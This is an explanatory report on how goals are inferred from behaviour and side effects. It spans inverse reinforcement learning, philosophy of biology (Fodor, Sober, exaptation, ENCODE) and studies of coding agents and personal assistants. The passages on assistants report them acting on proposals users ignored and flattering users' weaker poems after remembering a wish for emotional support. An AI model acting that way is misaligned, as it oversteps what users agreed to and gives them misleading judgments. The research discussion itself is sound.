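If the new reward function described Alice, she would love stepping onto the carpet and be indifferent to the kitchen. Yet her best route is the same under both functions. Going straight to the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the new ones. If she pauses for one step on the carpet, both totals fall to 8.1. Whatever she gains by entering a state, she loses when she leaves it, so the additions shift the value of every route from the same starting point by the same amount. Even her mistakes would look the same, because a noisily rational person responds only to differences in value.

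The repayment matters because if the engineers had added only the 9 for stepping onto the carpet, walking back and forth between hall and carpet forever would be worth about 47, compared with 18 for going to the kitchen.

Recent work makes the extent of this ambiguity precise. A lemma in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal and gives the states those values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model itself and not from the estimation method, so better statistics cannot remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones.

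Fixing some of the rewards in advance can narrow down which reward functions fit. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that knowing the reward of a single "anchor" action in each state determines all the others. If standing still is worth 0 to Alice everywhere, the carpet-loving reward function is wrong, because it gives her −1 for standing on the carpet. But if standing there bothers her slightly, the same assumption leads to a wrong answer, and we can't detect the error from her behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that a reward function with the same value everywhere fits any behaviour. It adds constraints and then chooses the reward function that scores the observed people's behaviour furthest above some behaviour known to be much worse.

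Shah and colleagues also restricted the possible rewards in this way by using weighted sums of features, which could not give Alice a reward of 9 for entering the carpet and −1 for staying on it. But this did not resolve the confusion about the train and the batteries.

### Which ambiguities do harm

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will do with the answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. The ambiguity in the carpet example is therefore harmless as long as the robot only has to find the best route for Alice through the same three rooms. Skalse and Abate show that if Alice is noisily rational, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all possible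 ways of behaving in the same order. If she is perfectly rational, her behaviour usually reveals only what is best, so a robot that cannot carry out the best plan has no basis for choosing among the others.

Mistakes can therefore be informative. Suppose people compare short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. If they never err, their answers give only an order. If they err as the noisy formula predicts, their answers also show the size of the differences. Someone who prefers one option 88 times in 100 values it about 2 units more than the other (with β at 1). Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every possible move. The size of the differences matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, whether a robot should risk a vase to save a battery depends partly on how much more the vase is worth. But this method works only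 if real mistakes follow the formula closely.

The harmless ambiguities become harmful when circumstances change. If the potential on the carpet is raised from 10 to 100, the new rewards still send Alice to the kitchen at a discount factor of 0.9, because entering it from the carpet is worth −90 and standing on the carpet forever is worth −100. For a less patient robot with a discount factor of 0.8, standing there forever is worth −50 under the same rewards, so it would walk onto the carpet and never leave.

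A change in how the world works can have the same effect. Suppose half the vases placed on a wobbly shelf fall. One reward function gives 1,000 when a vase stays up and −1,000 when it falls, and another does the reverse. Both average zero, so they predict the same behaviour. If someone steadies the shelf so that only 49 vases in 100 fall, placing a vase there is worth 20 under the first and −20 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the standard models of behaviour, no guarantee holds after even a small change of this sort or in the discount factor. The result about the shelf requires rewards that depend on what happens after an action. It is also a worst case, since few people have such peculiar wishes, but a household robot may well have a steadier hand than its owner, which would change the odds of a vase falling.

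Economists face a wider version of the problem because they often have to infer what people believe as well as what they want. Alice may avoid a route because she dislikes it or because she wrongly thinks it is blocked. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone is not enough to work out a person's patience, rewards and beliefs, so researchers have to make assumptions about some of them. But it also reports that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits the behaviour.

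### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar problem. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor considers a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, nearly all the small dark things in the air are flies, so a frog that snaps at small dark things eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Selection favours both equally, so Fodor doubts that the snap was selected for catching flies rather than small dark things.

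A breeder's intentions determine which trait she is selecting for. Fodor's Granny grows zinnias for market, and the ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots. She selects them for their price, not their roots, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini built the central philosophical argument of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) on this. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains the key step in their argument. Selection for one trait and not its companion requires certain claims to be true about what would have happened if the two traits had not occurred together, and only a mind or a law about selection could make those claims true. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept neither a mind behind natural selection nor laws about it.

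Sober gives an example of such a law from Fisher's model of sex ratios. In any population where mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males are in the majority, there will be selection for producing daughters. Sober also doubts that a law is always necessary. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini don't require a law about mud to accept that mud made Napoleon lose the battle of Waterloo, and Sober asks why an explanation of one trait's spread should have to meet a stricter standard.

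In his main reply, he returns to causes. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, and the two always occur together. But an animal would live if its heart pumped silently and die if its heart only thumped. Pumping and thumping therefore have different effects on survival, though the difference would appear only in cases that never arise in nature. Biologists can create some of those cases, for instance by disabling one of two genes that always occur together.

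Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they had never denied any of this. They called it "preposterous" to say that there is no fact about which trait causes success, or that science cannot discover it. They objected that the theory of natural selection does not itself distinguish that trait from the traits that accompany it. Sober answers that the theory has nothing more to supply, because this causal difference is all that "selection for" means. No general theory contains the particulars of every case (the theory of gravity doesn't list the masses of the planets), so the argument against natural selection fails.

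Finding the cause is still difficult in practice. A characteristic that appears advantageous may be only a side effect of some other property that varied and was inherited, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

Sober's account gives a reasonable answer for the frog if we separate what triggers the snap from what the snap was selected for. If frogs also snap at pellets, the trigger is small, dark, moving things. But snapping helped frogs reproduce because it fed them, and pellets would not have. The snap was therefore selected for getting food, which in that pond meant flies, through a detector that responds to specks.

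### What more evidence can settle

Granny's case is easier than the frog's in one respect, because she has a purpose, but an observer still has to discover it. If the best-selling zinnias one year have poor roots, an observer can tell from her choice whether she goes by price or roots. More varied evidence also reduces the ambiguity that potentials create. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that watching a rational person in every possible situation would leave only the scale of the rewards and an added constant undecided, and neither affects what the person prefers.

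Observing a person in more circumstances can't distinguish R from −R, because an anti-rational person is anti-rational in all of them. Sober concedes that his sorting toy has a similar ambiguity, since it could equally be said to select for large balls or small ones, depending on whether the user wants balls at the top or the bottom. Biologists don't face this problem because natural selection has a fixed direction, favouring traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. A robot can't learn the direction from its owner's behaviour, so it has to assume one, though that assumption may be very safe.

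Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example that contains both kinds of ambiguity. Another Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the odds that she will win, or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and judges from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand the two wishes are exact opposites, yet both lead her to match the bet. If she knew that Bob held the tens, an Alice who wanted money would fold, and one who wanted to charm him would stay in. An observer could then tell the two explanations apart, but only by assuming that she is trying to get what she wants.

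## Which side effects are likely to be taken for goals

Even if we can assume that Alice is trying to get what she wants, we still have to work out which results of her actions she wanted. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine. The buyer gets an espresso, loses the coin, and wastes some water and electricity. All three results occur every time, so watching more people buy coffee can't show which one they want. We know only because we can imagine other machines. People would probably keep using a machine that wasted nothing, but they would stop putting coins into one that made no coffee.

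### Three confounding effects

Compagno uses the term *confounding effects* for results that accompany the intended one and can mislead an observer. In the main example, practising sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals. An observer guesses that people practise sport to be fit. This guess could be wrong in three ways, each named for where the real goal lies among these effects.

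If people want to live longer, their goal is a *further effect*, and the observer stopped too early in the chain of effects. Fitness is still a target, since people want it as a means, but the observer has mistaken it for an end. A robot that makes this mistake will keep supplying the means after nobody needs them. For example, it might keep changing the toy train's batteries for years after the child who played with the train has left home.

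Suppose an observer guesses that people want to get fit, when they only want to lose weight and fitness is a consequence. Their goal is then a *mediating effect*, one that lies between the action and the effect the observer guessed. This mistake is easy to make in a house, because the later effects of an action are often the most conspicuous. Alice may water a plant only to keep it alive, but after a few years it covers half the window, and a robot might conclude that she wanted shade.

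If people want medals, their goal is a *parallel effect*, on a different causal branch from fitness. The coin and the wasted water are likewise on a different branch from the coffee. Compagno proposes separating such effects by blocking one and seeing whether people still act. A robot that finds only a finished room has had no chance to do this.

### Five more classes

This scheme assumes that one person chose freely and has kept the same goals since. Rooms and codebases often have a messier history. The five classes below are new to this report, although some of the examples come from published sources. Two of the classes, used-up means and traces of the route, are kinds of parallel effect that are especially easy to see in a room. The other three (unavoidable results, remains of abandoned goals, and compromises) arise when one of the scheme's assumptions fails.

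*Used-up means* are resources someone consumes to reach a goal, such as a spent coin, a drained battery or the flour missing from a bag. Because the goal can't be reached without the loss, the two always occur together, and a program can wrongly infer that the person also wanted the loss.

Shah and colleagues' prior, a normal distribution centred on zero, also makes their program more likely to make this mistake, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the train runs and a battery is missing in every history that fits the room, and that explaining the room takes a total weight of 2. Putting all of it on the running train gives a sum of 2² + 0² = 4. Splitting it equally between liking the running train and disliking batteries gives 1² + 1² = 2. The prior therefore makes it more probable that Alice has both preferences weakly than that she has only a strong preference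 for the running train.

*Traces of the route* are marks people leave on their way to something else, like a worn carpet or a list of web pages someone clicked through to reach the right one. The program rewards features that are unusually common in the histories it considers, so it can reward these marks too.

An *unavoidable result* comes from a constraint. A program that wrongly treats other options as available will mistake it for a choice. For example, a company may store dates as plain text because its first database could store only text. A newcomer who doesn't know this might think someone preferred that format.

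*Remains of abandoned goals* include a cot in a house where the children have grown up, or a feature a programmer started and dropped. They stay because clearing them away takes effort. A program that infers one fixed set of weights for the whole history can't represent a wish that has ended, so it has to treat the cot as something people want now.

*Compromises* are results that several people produced together and none of them wanted. Suppose one resident would like the heating at 18 degrees and another at 22, and they settle on 20. A program that assumes the house has only one resident will infer that this person prefers 20. If one of the two then goes away for a month, a robot that keeps the house at 20 is maintaining a temperature the remaining resident doesn't want. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their own method treats the observed state as the work of one person, although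 people in real surroundings limit one another's choices, and they expect such cases to need new algorithms.

A person or program that checks an inferred goal can go through the following questions.

| Class | Question about the supposed goal | New here |
|---|---|---|
| Further effect | Does it lead to something else that the person may want? | No |
| Mediating effect | Did the person already have what they wanted before it came about? | No |
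| Parallel effect | Did the same action have another result that would explain it? | No |
| Used-up means | Is something missing that the person needed for another result? | Yes |
| Trace of the route | Would anyone going to the same place have left this mark? | Yes |
| Unavoidable result | Could the person have brought about anything else? | Yes |
| Remains of an abandoned goal | Has anyone used or maintained it lately? | Yes |
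| Compromise | Did several people shape it, and would any of them have chosen it alone? | Yes |

The classes overlap. Wear on a carpet is a trace of the route, and it is also unavoidable if the carpet covers the only way to the door. An answer that points to one of the classes shows that the feature has another explanation, which the checker has to rule out. The feature could still be a goal, since Alice may like the shade as well as the plant.

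### Errors in the simulated rooms

The five test rooms of Shah and colleagues contain several of these mistakes.

| Room | What the program got right | Mistaken or missing weight | Harm to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | Penalty for broken vases | Small positive weight on carpets | None |
| Toy train | Penalties for a broken vase or train, and no weight on the train's position | None reported | None |
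| Apple trees | Positive weight on apples in the basket | Negative weight on apples on trees, small positive weight on carrying apples | None |
| Batteries | Positive weight on a running train | Negative weight on batteries | None |
| Vase far from Alice's route | | Almost no weight on broken vases | The robot broke the vase |

The program inferred a liking for carpets from a trace of Alice's route, and this liking almost disappeared when the program no longer assumed a known starting point for her. The apple trees produced two different errors. The program treated carrying apples as a goal in itself, although Alice had to carry them to get them into the basket. It also inferred that she disliked apples on trees, because every apple in the basket had come from a tree. As with the inferred dislike of batteries, the program mistook using up a resource for a second goal.

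None of these mistaken weights made the robot behave worse, partly because some of them favored the same behavior as the real goal. Shah and colleagues tried two versions of the battery room. In the easier version, the robot's instructions rewarded it for keeping the train running. In the harder one, the instructions mentioned only the purple door. The robot kept the train supplied in both. The supposed dislike of batteries gave it another reason to do so, because the only thing it could do with a battery in that room was put it in the train.

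The same weights would cause a problem if the room also had a bin. Suppose the inferred reward is 2 when the train is running and −1 for every battery left in the drawer, and the drawer holds two. Putting one battery into the stopped train raises the total from −2 to 1. Throwing away the other would raise it to 2. A robot that planned only a short way ahead would throw it away, leaving no battery for the train when it next needed one. In the orchard, a robot that could knock apples off a tree might strip it bare without bringing any to the basket.

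Shah and colleagues also tuned the balance between the instructions and the inferred reward, which may have hidden small errors. They could judge the results because they knew the true reward in every room, which nobody knows in a real house. The five rooms show that a program can infer wrong goals and still behave well, but they give little idea of how often this would happen elsewhere.

### Goals that leave no evidence

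In the five rooms, the program's only harmful error was missing a goal. The distant vase's survival and the train's position were not evidence of what Alice wanted, so the program gave both roughly zero weight. This was correct for the train's position, but Alice did care about the vase. A weight of zero makes the robot indifferent to something whether there is no evidence that Alice cares about it or there is evidence that she doesn't.

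Two simpler methods left the distant vase intact because they don't use any information about what Alice did. One is the rival method that broke the toy train because it penalised any change. The other, relative reachability, penalises actions that put other states of the world out of reach, such as breaking something that nobody can mend. Both avoid missing a goal by treating nearly everything in the room as one, but they also penalised putting a battery in the train as damage. In the harder version of the battery room they let the train stop, and neither picked any apples.

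Shah and colleagues also describe a much larger omission. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, and it is there despite what they do. A program that looks for the results of human effort would not infer that people want to breathe. Shah and colleagues thought this mattered little for household robots but could become important for more capable systems. Such a program could miss smaller goods too. For example, a family may have bought a house because the street is quiet, but nothing in the house would show that.

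A wrong assumption about time can also hide a goal. The program has to assume how many steps Alice had before the robot arrived. If she collected two apples and the program assumes she had 100 steps, it infers that she hardly cared about apples, although she may not have had time to collect more. The same overestimate did not harm the inferences about what to avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is better evidence that someone was careful. When the program assumed that she had taken only one or two actions, its inferences remained quite uncertain, because those actions could have served many different goals.

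### Coding agents and existing code

Language models' wider knowledge of the world might help them avoid the cruder of these mistakes, but few studies test this directly. A direct test would give a model a room, a codebase or a set of records whose history the experimenters know, and count how often it reports an unintended feature as intended. Most of the closest evidence is about *coding agents*, language models that can read and change a software project's files and run programs. It shows what the agents do with existing code, and only indirectly what they infer the developers want.

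In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a function to a small web application for managing tasks. They studied six choices that don't affect whether the code works, such as whether the program sends a task's number as the number 1 or as the text "1". With no similar code to look at, the agents made the same choices as one another in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing files made the opposite choice, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 runs.

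That result is less striking than it sounds, because the instructions told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. Doing so is also often sensible, since a project is easier to maintain if its parts match. But the agents behaved similarly in four real open-source projects, where they had no guidance about the choice. When deciding how to report errors, they followed the closest existing code in all 945 working, classifiable results. For another choice, they did so in 355 of 417.

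The influence of which file an example was in is harder to defend, because a developer's preference is no stronger in one file than in another. In one test, two of the three most closely related files sent task numbers as text and the third did not. One of the agents, GPT-6 Sol, adopted the text format in none of 15 runs or in all 15, depending on which two files used it. Another agent, tested on a different choice, adopted it in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the file that lists tasks, but in none when two examples were in the other files. The agents may have paid most attention to the file that lists tasks because it resembles the new function, which fetches a single task, but Zhu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

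Existing code shows what earlier developers chose but seldom why. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a long chain of conditions where a simple lookup table would do may come from an old requirement or from somebody's taste. If it came from a requirement that no longer applies, the chain is left over from a constraint, and copying it serves no purpose. A written rule that a new choice takes precedence over existing code works well. With such a rule in the task, agents followed the new choice and produced working code in 59 of 60 runs, compared with 38 of 60 when they had only an example of the choice.

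Both options were acceptable in those experiments, so copying did no harm. Security flaws are a clearer kind of side effect, since hardly any developer wants them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took real C and C++ projects, removed code that had once contained a known flaw, and asked five agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions with the same request. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the relevant safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. Nobody told the agents to imitate the existing code. When the similar code lacked the check, the agents produced code that compiled and withstood a known attack 35 percentage points less often on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 91% to 42%.

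The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need the existing code. In 96 other tasks, three agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated, finished ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Flaws in the existing applications made little consistent difference if they were of a type that could not occur in the new one.

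Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about the flawed code they had written for the C and C++ projects. Asked to review the code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Asked instead why the code was written that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in about 76% of their explanations. So in most cases the agents could tell that the missing check was a mistake, and they probably did not believe the developers wanted it missing. They copied a pattern because of what it did, and the flaw came with it, so in Sober's terms there was copying *of* the flaw but not *for* it. A model's explanation of its own output may be unreliable, but the paired tasks show the influence of the surrounding code without relying on such explanations.

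Telling the agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the web tasks, agents given this warning also benefited less from good examples than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning apparently made the agents rely less on all the existing code, without making them better at distinguishing deliberate choices from careless ones.

In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied something close to the remains of an abandoned goal. Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores, and leave it in the file. The researchers found such code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects. For their experiment, they cut the known defective lines out of 1,000 files and put them back nearby as a comment. They then had two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap.

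The defective commented-out code increased defects by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the assistant and the model, and by up to 58% in the worst position. Commented-out code without the defect led to fewer defects than the defective kind, so the content of the comment mattered. Labelling the defective code as vulnerable made little difference overall, and telling the assistants not to refer to it reduced defects by at most 22%. The models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current agents might do better. However, the much newer agents that Sun and colleagues tested still copied flaws from working code.

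Agents can also pay too little attention to what developers built on purpose. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks in the same project. The agents read 84% of the relevant existing code on the first task but only 35% by the fifth. Showing them the full source of their earlier work barely helped. This resembles the distant vase more than the carpet, because an agent that never looks at a piece of code has no reason to preserve it.

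### Records of what users said and did

Personal assistants that keep notes on their users provide the closest thing to a direct test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down all future sales pitches without asking. In one version of the conversation, the user accepts. In another, the user moves on without responding. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

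The assistants were poor at telling the two apart, even when they had the whole conversation. Chen and colleagues compared histories in which the user ignored a proposal with histories in which the assistant never made it. The assistant was 23 to 44 percentage points more likely, depending on the model, to carry out the proposal if it had made it and been ignored. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, also kept their own notes. They had recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that stayed in these notes as confirmed information or facts about the user.

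The conversations were artificial, but the experimenters knew that the user had agreed to nothing, so these are real cases of an assistant inferring a wish that the user didn't have. They don't fit any of the eight classes well, because the misleading trace came from the assistant itself. A household robot could make the same mistake if it lined up the shoes one evening and the next morning took the neat row as evidence that its owner likes neatness. Before using the questions in the table, a checker should find out which traces the robot left.

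Side effects are taken for goals partly because notes about a user tend to omit the evidence behind them. *HabitusMem (2026)* describes how memory systems store an incidental observation in the same form as a preference that many interactions have confirmed. If someone buys a gift for a friend, the purchase is weak evidence of the buyer's own taste, but the note may record only that the user bought it. HabitusMem's remedy is to store each belief with its evidence, scope and status. That could also help with information left over from abandoned goals, such as the old delivery address of a user who has moved.

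An assistant can also go wrong by applying a user's genuine wish too widely. In *The Memory Trap (2026)*, agents kept a memory of harmless conversations with users who wanted emotional support. In later sessions, the agents missed errors in mathematics and fallacies in arguments, and Sonnet 4.6 favoured the user's weaker poems 55% of the time, up from 21% without the memory. The users' earlier wish for comfort was no reason to think they wanted flattering judgments of their poems.

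Evidence about rooms is the thinnest. *Inferring the Unspoken (2025)* tested whether agents in simulated or physical spaces can infer unstated preferences from demonstrations. The agents recovered 52% of preferences about the order of actions, such as going to the sink before using a knife. That figure doesn't measure how often they inferred a preference that didn't exist, as they might if a person went to the sink first only because it was nearer the door. Research on tidying, such as *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, likewise tests whether a robot can predict where a user would put things. A robot can do well at that by reproducing a habit the user never thought about. A better test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask people which features of their own shelves they intended, then ask a model the same question about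 the same shelves.

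## Deciding which kind of purpose is being claimed

Researchers who ran that test would first have to decide what they were asking. Suppose Alice keeps a jar of sweets on the top kitchen shelf. She put it there eight years ago to keep it out of a small child's reach. The child can reach it now, but Alice leaves it there because that is where she looks for it. The jar also happens to stop a row of cookbooks from falling over. "What is the jar up there for?" therefore has three reasonable answers, depending on whether the question is why the jar was put there, why it has stayed, or what it does now. A model could give one of these answers while Alice had another in mind, and the researchers would mark it wrong even though it had interpreted the shelf correctly.

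So the first step in checking a supposed goal is to decide which of the three questions it answers, because evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

### Two accounts of function

Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of what a function is. The first depends on history and goes back to Larry Wright in the 1970s. For Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In Sober's example of the heart, that effect is pumping, and the thumping is a side effect. Ruth Millikan later built a fuller account on the history of selection. A heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts pumped, which helped animals leave descendants with hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why it counts as defective.

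Robert Cummins's 1975 account of function does not depend on a part's history. Someone who wants to know a part's function picks something the whole system can do, breaks that capacity down into simpler ones, and finds out what the part contributes. The heart's function in circulation is to pump, because pumping is how it helps move the blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy* explains that this is the more liberal account, because any part has a function if it contributes to a capacity that someone is interested in. For someone interested in how doctors detect a leaking valve, the heart's thumping has a function too.

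On Cummins's account, Alice's jar is a bookend even if she has never noticed. The answer is less definite on the history-based account, because "why it is there" can mean why it arrived or why it has stayed, and her reasons changed when the child grew.

### Skull sutures and feathers

Biologists have run these questions together under the word "adaptation". Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that some biologists used the word only for traits that selection had built for their present use, while others used it for any trait that now helps an organism survive and reproduce. They proposed "aptation" as a neutral word for any useful trait, with adaptations and exaptations as its two kinds. Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues (2022), in *More Thumbs Than Rules*, recommend calling a trait an aptation until there is enough evidence to say which kind it is. One of their examples is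 catching a ball by running so that the angle of one's gaze to it stays constant. This works well in football, but predators used it to catch prey long before the game existed.

Gould and Vrba took their first case from Darwin. A young mammal's skull bones are separated by unfused seams called sutures, which let the head change shape during birth. Darwin pointed out in 1859 that young birds and reptiles have sutures too, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. He inferred that sutures came from "the laws of growth" and that mammals took advantage of them later. Someone who had studied only mammals could easily conclude that sutures evolved to help with birth.

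Darwin noted that animals that hatch from eggs also have skull sutures. Sutures are therefore probably older than the kind of birth they now make easier, which would mean they did not arise for it. This comparison is much weaker evidence of why mammals still have them. Selection may now keep the sutures open because a mammal whose skull fused too early might die at birth, and it may also have changed the age at which they close, but the comparison can't settle either point.

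The evidence about feathers comes from fossils. *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest bird known when Gould and Vrba wrote, was covered in feathers, but its skeleton suggested that it was capable of only the simplest flight. Several researchers had therefore proposed that feathers first kept animals warm. One of them, John Ostrom, suggested that larger feathers on the arms then helped in catching insects, and that flight came later. Gould and Vrba did not endorse this sequence, but they said that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers came before flight. Later finds showed that the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly, according to Live Science's *Exaptation*.

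Feathers appeared before flight, so flight was not their original use. That order does not establish what the original use was. Warmth is one candidate, but a fossil of a flightless animal with feathers fits others equally well.

The order is also a poor guide to modern feathers. Once birds were flying, selection reshaped their feathers for flight, and Gould and Vrba called such changes *secondary adaptations*. Even as a historical question, "Are feathers for flight?" has no single answer, because the basic structure of a feather did not arise for flight but many details of a modern wing feather did.

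The black heron of Africa shows how finely one may have to divide a trait. It fishes in shallow water with its wings stretched forward like an umbrella, and their shade helps it see the fish. Its wings seem no different from those of close relatives that don't fish this way, so as sunshades they are exaptations. But the posture appears to be inherited, and Gould and Vrba counted it as an adaptation for fishing.

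Some biologists think the term "exaptation" was a mistake. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, uses penguins to make the case. The earliest known penguins already swam and could not fly, but their wings were less modified for swimming than those of later penguins. Selection adapted an existing structure to a new use, which the post argues needs no special term. The complaint is fair, because most adaptations probably began as something else. But a biologist who drops the term still has to ask which features of the flipper are older than swimming and which came after it.

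Sometimes nobody knows which trait selection favoured and which followed as a by-product. Female spotted hyenas have external genitals that look almost exactly like the male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, could think of no other purpose for this anatomy and inferred that it had evolved for these meetings. Gould and Vrba suggested that it was instead a by-product of high levels of male hormones, which selection had favoured because they made females large and dominant. Measurements published in 1979 fitted this idea. Female spotted hyenas had as much of these hormones in their blood as males did, while females of two related species had much less than their males and lacked the unusual anatomy. But the hormone levels would be the same if, as Gould and Vrba admitted was possible, selection had favoured the anatomy,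 and size and dominance had followed as by-products.

### How much of the human genome has a function

Some biologists had argued that organisms carry repeated copies of many stretches of DNA because the spare copies allow new genes to evolve later. Gould and Vrba replied that a future benefit can't explain why the copies exist now. Some may have spread simply because they tend to get copied, and a few of these turned out to be useful.

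The debate over what all this DNA is for intensified in 2012, when an international project called ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) published its main results. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* reported biochemical functions for 80.4% of the genome. Many commentators concluded that "junk DNA", the large part of the genome that supposedly does nothing for the organism, did not exist.

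The consortium counted a piece of DNA as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein, or showed a "reproducible biochemical signature". One of its tests used an enzyme that cuts DNA most easily where the DNA is exposed. Since the cell's machinery needs access to the DNA that regulates genes, the researchers took exposure as a sign of regulation. Other tests detected DNA that cells had copied into RNA, or chemical marks on histones, the proteins DNA winds around. A piece of DNA had to pass only one test in one of the 147 cell types studied.

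Evolutionary estimates rely on mutations, which occur throughout the genome. Carriers of harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, which biologists call *purifying selection*, so DNA that matters changes more slowly than DNA that does not. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) compares the genomes of pairs of mammals and measures the distances between places where one had gained or lost a piece of DNA. Long stretches without any such change were much more common than they would be if no change did harm. From the excess, the paper estimates that purifying selection now acts on 8.2% of the human genome, about a tenth of ENCODE's figure. A later comparison of 240 mammals, reviewed in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023), raised the estimate to at least 11.6%.

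| What the researchers counted | Share of the human genome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any activity that ENCODE detected | 80.4% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| DNA copied into RNA | 62% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| Regions rich in histone marks | 56.1% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| Exposed DNA | 15.2% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
| Short sites where regulatory proteins seem to touch the DNA | 8.5% | ENCODE Project Consortium |
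| DNA under purifying selection across mammals | at least 11.6% | Ponting |
| DNA under purifying selection now | 8.2% | Rands and colleagues |
| DNA under purifying selection in both humans and mice since they diverged | 2.2% | Rands and colleagues |

Much of the gap between 80% and 8% comes from the two meanings of "function". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, critics such as Ford Doolittle and Dan Graur argued that biologists normally mean an effect that selection has favoured, while ENCODE had counted anything DNA currently does. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* illustrates the mistake with a car that hits a pedestrian. If every effect were a function, harming the pedestrian would be a function of the car's hood, and denting the hood would be a function of the pedestrian.

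The different meanings explain only part of the gap. Even Cummins counted a part as having a function only if it contributed to some capacity of the system, and a cell that copies a stretch of DNA into RNA by accident may gain no capacity from it. ENCODE's figure therefore measured activity, which is a weaker standard than either kind of function. Its tests were also coarse, often marking several hundred letters of DNA around a site where a protein attaches to only 6 to 15.

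ENCODE scientists gave their fullest reply in 2014, in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* by Kellis, Wold and colleagues. They conceded that biochemical activity alone does not prove function, and that cells make some RNA by accident because perfect control would take too many resources. For one major class of RNA, 70% of the DNA they had counted produced less than about one copy per cell. They gave no new percentage and said that the public map of active sites mattered far more than any estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

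They also argued that the evolutionary method misses some functional DNA. One stretch of DNA helps to switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults, but it shows almost no sign of conservation across mammals, partly because only primates make this switch. Rands and colleagues' results support this argument. They estimated that, outside protein-coding genes, half of the DNA under selection gained or lost that status within about 130 million years. A search for DNA that has mattered to both humans and mice since the two lineages split would find only about a quarter of what matters to humans now. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, go further and call the method circular because it measures conservation against DNA that researchers assume to be useless. If some of that DNA has a use, the estimate will be too low.

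Germain and colleagues defend ENCODE differently, arguing that it was a medical project. Someone looking for the causes of a disease needs to know what DNA does in patients, whatever its evolutionary history. ENCODE scientists made a similar point in *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014). They accepted the distinction between effects that selection has favoured and other things DNA does, but pointed out that researchers have linked variants in DNA with either kind of effect to human traits and disease.

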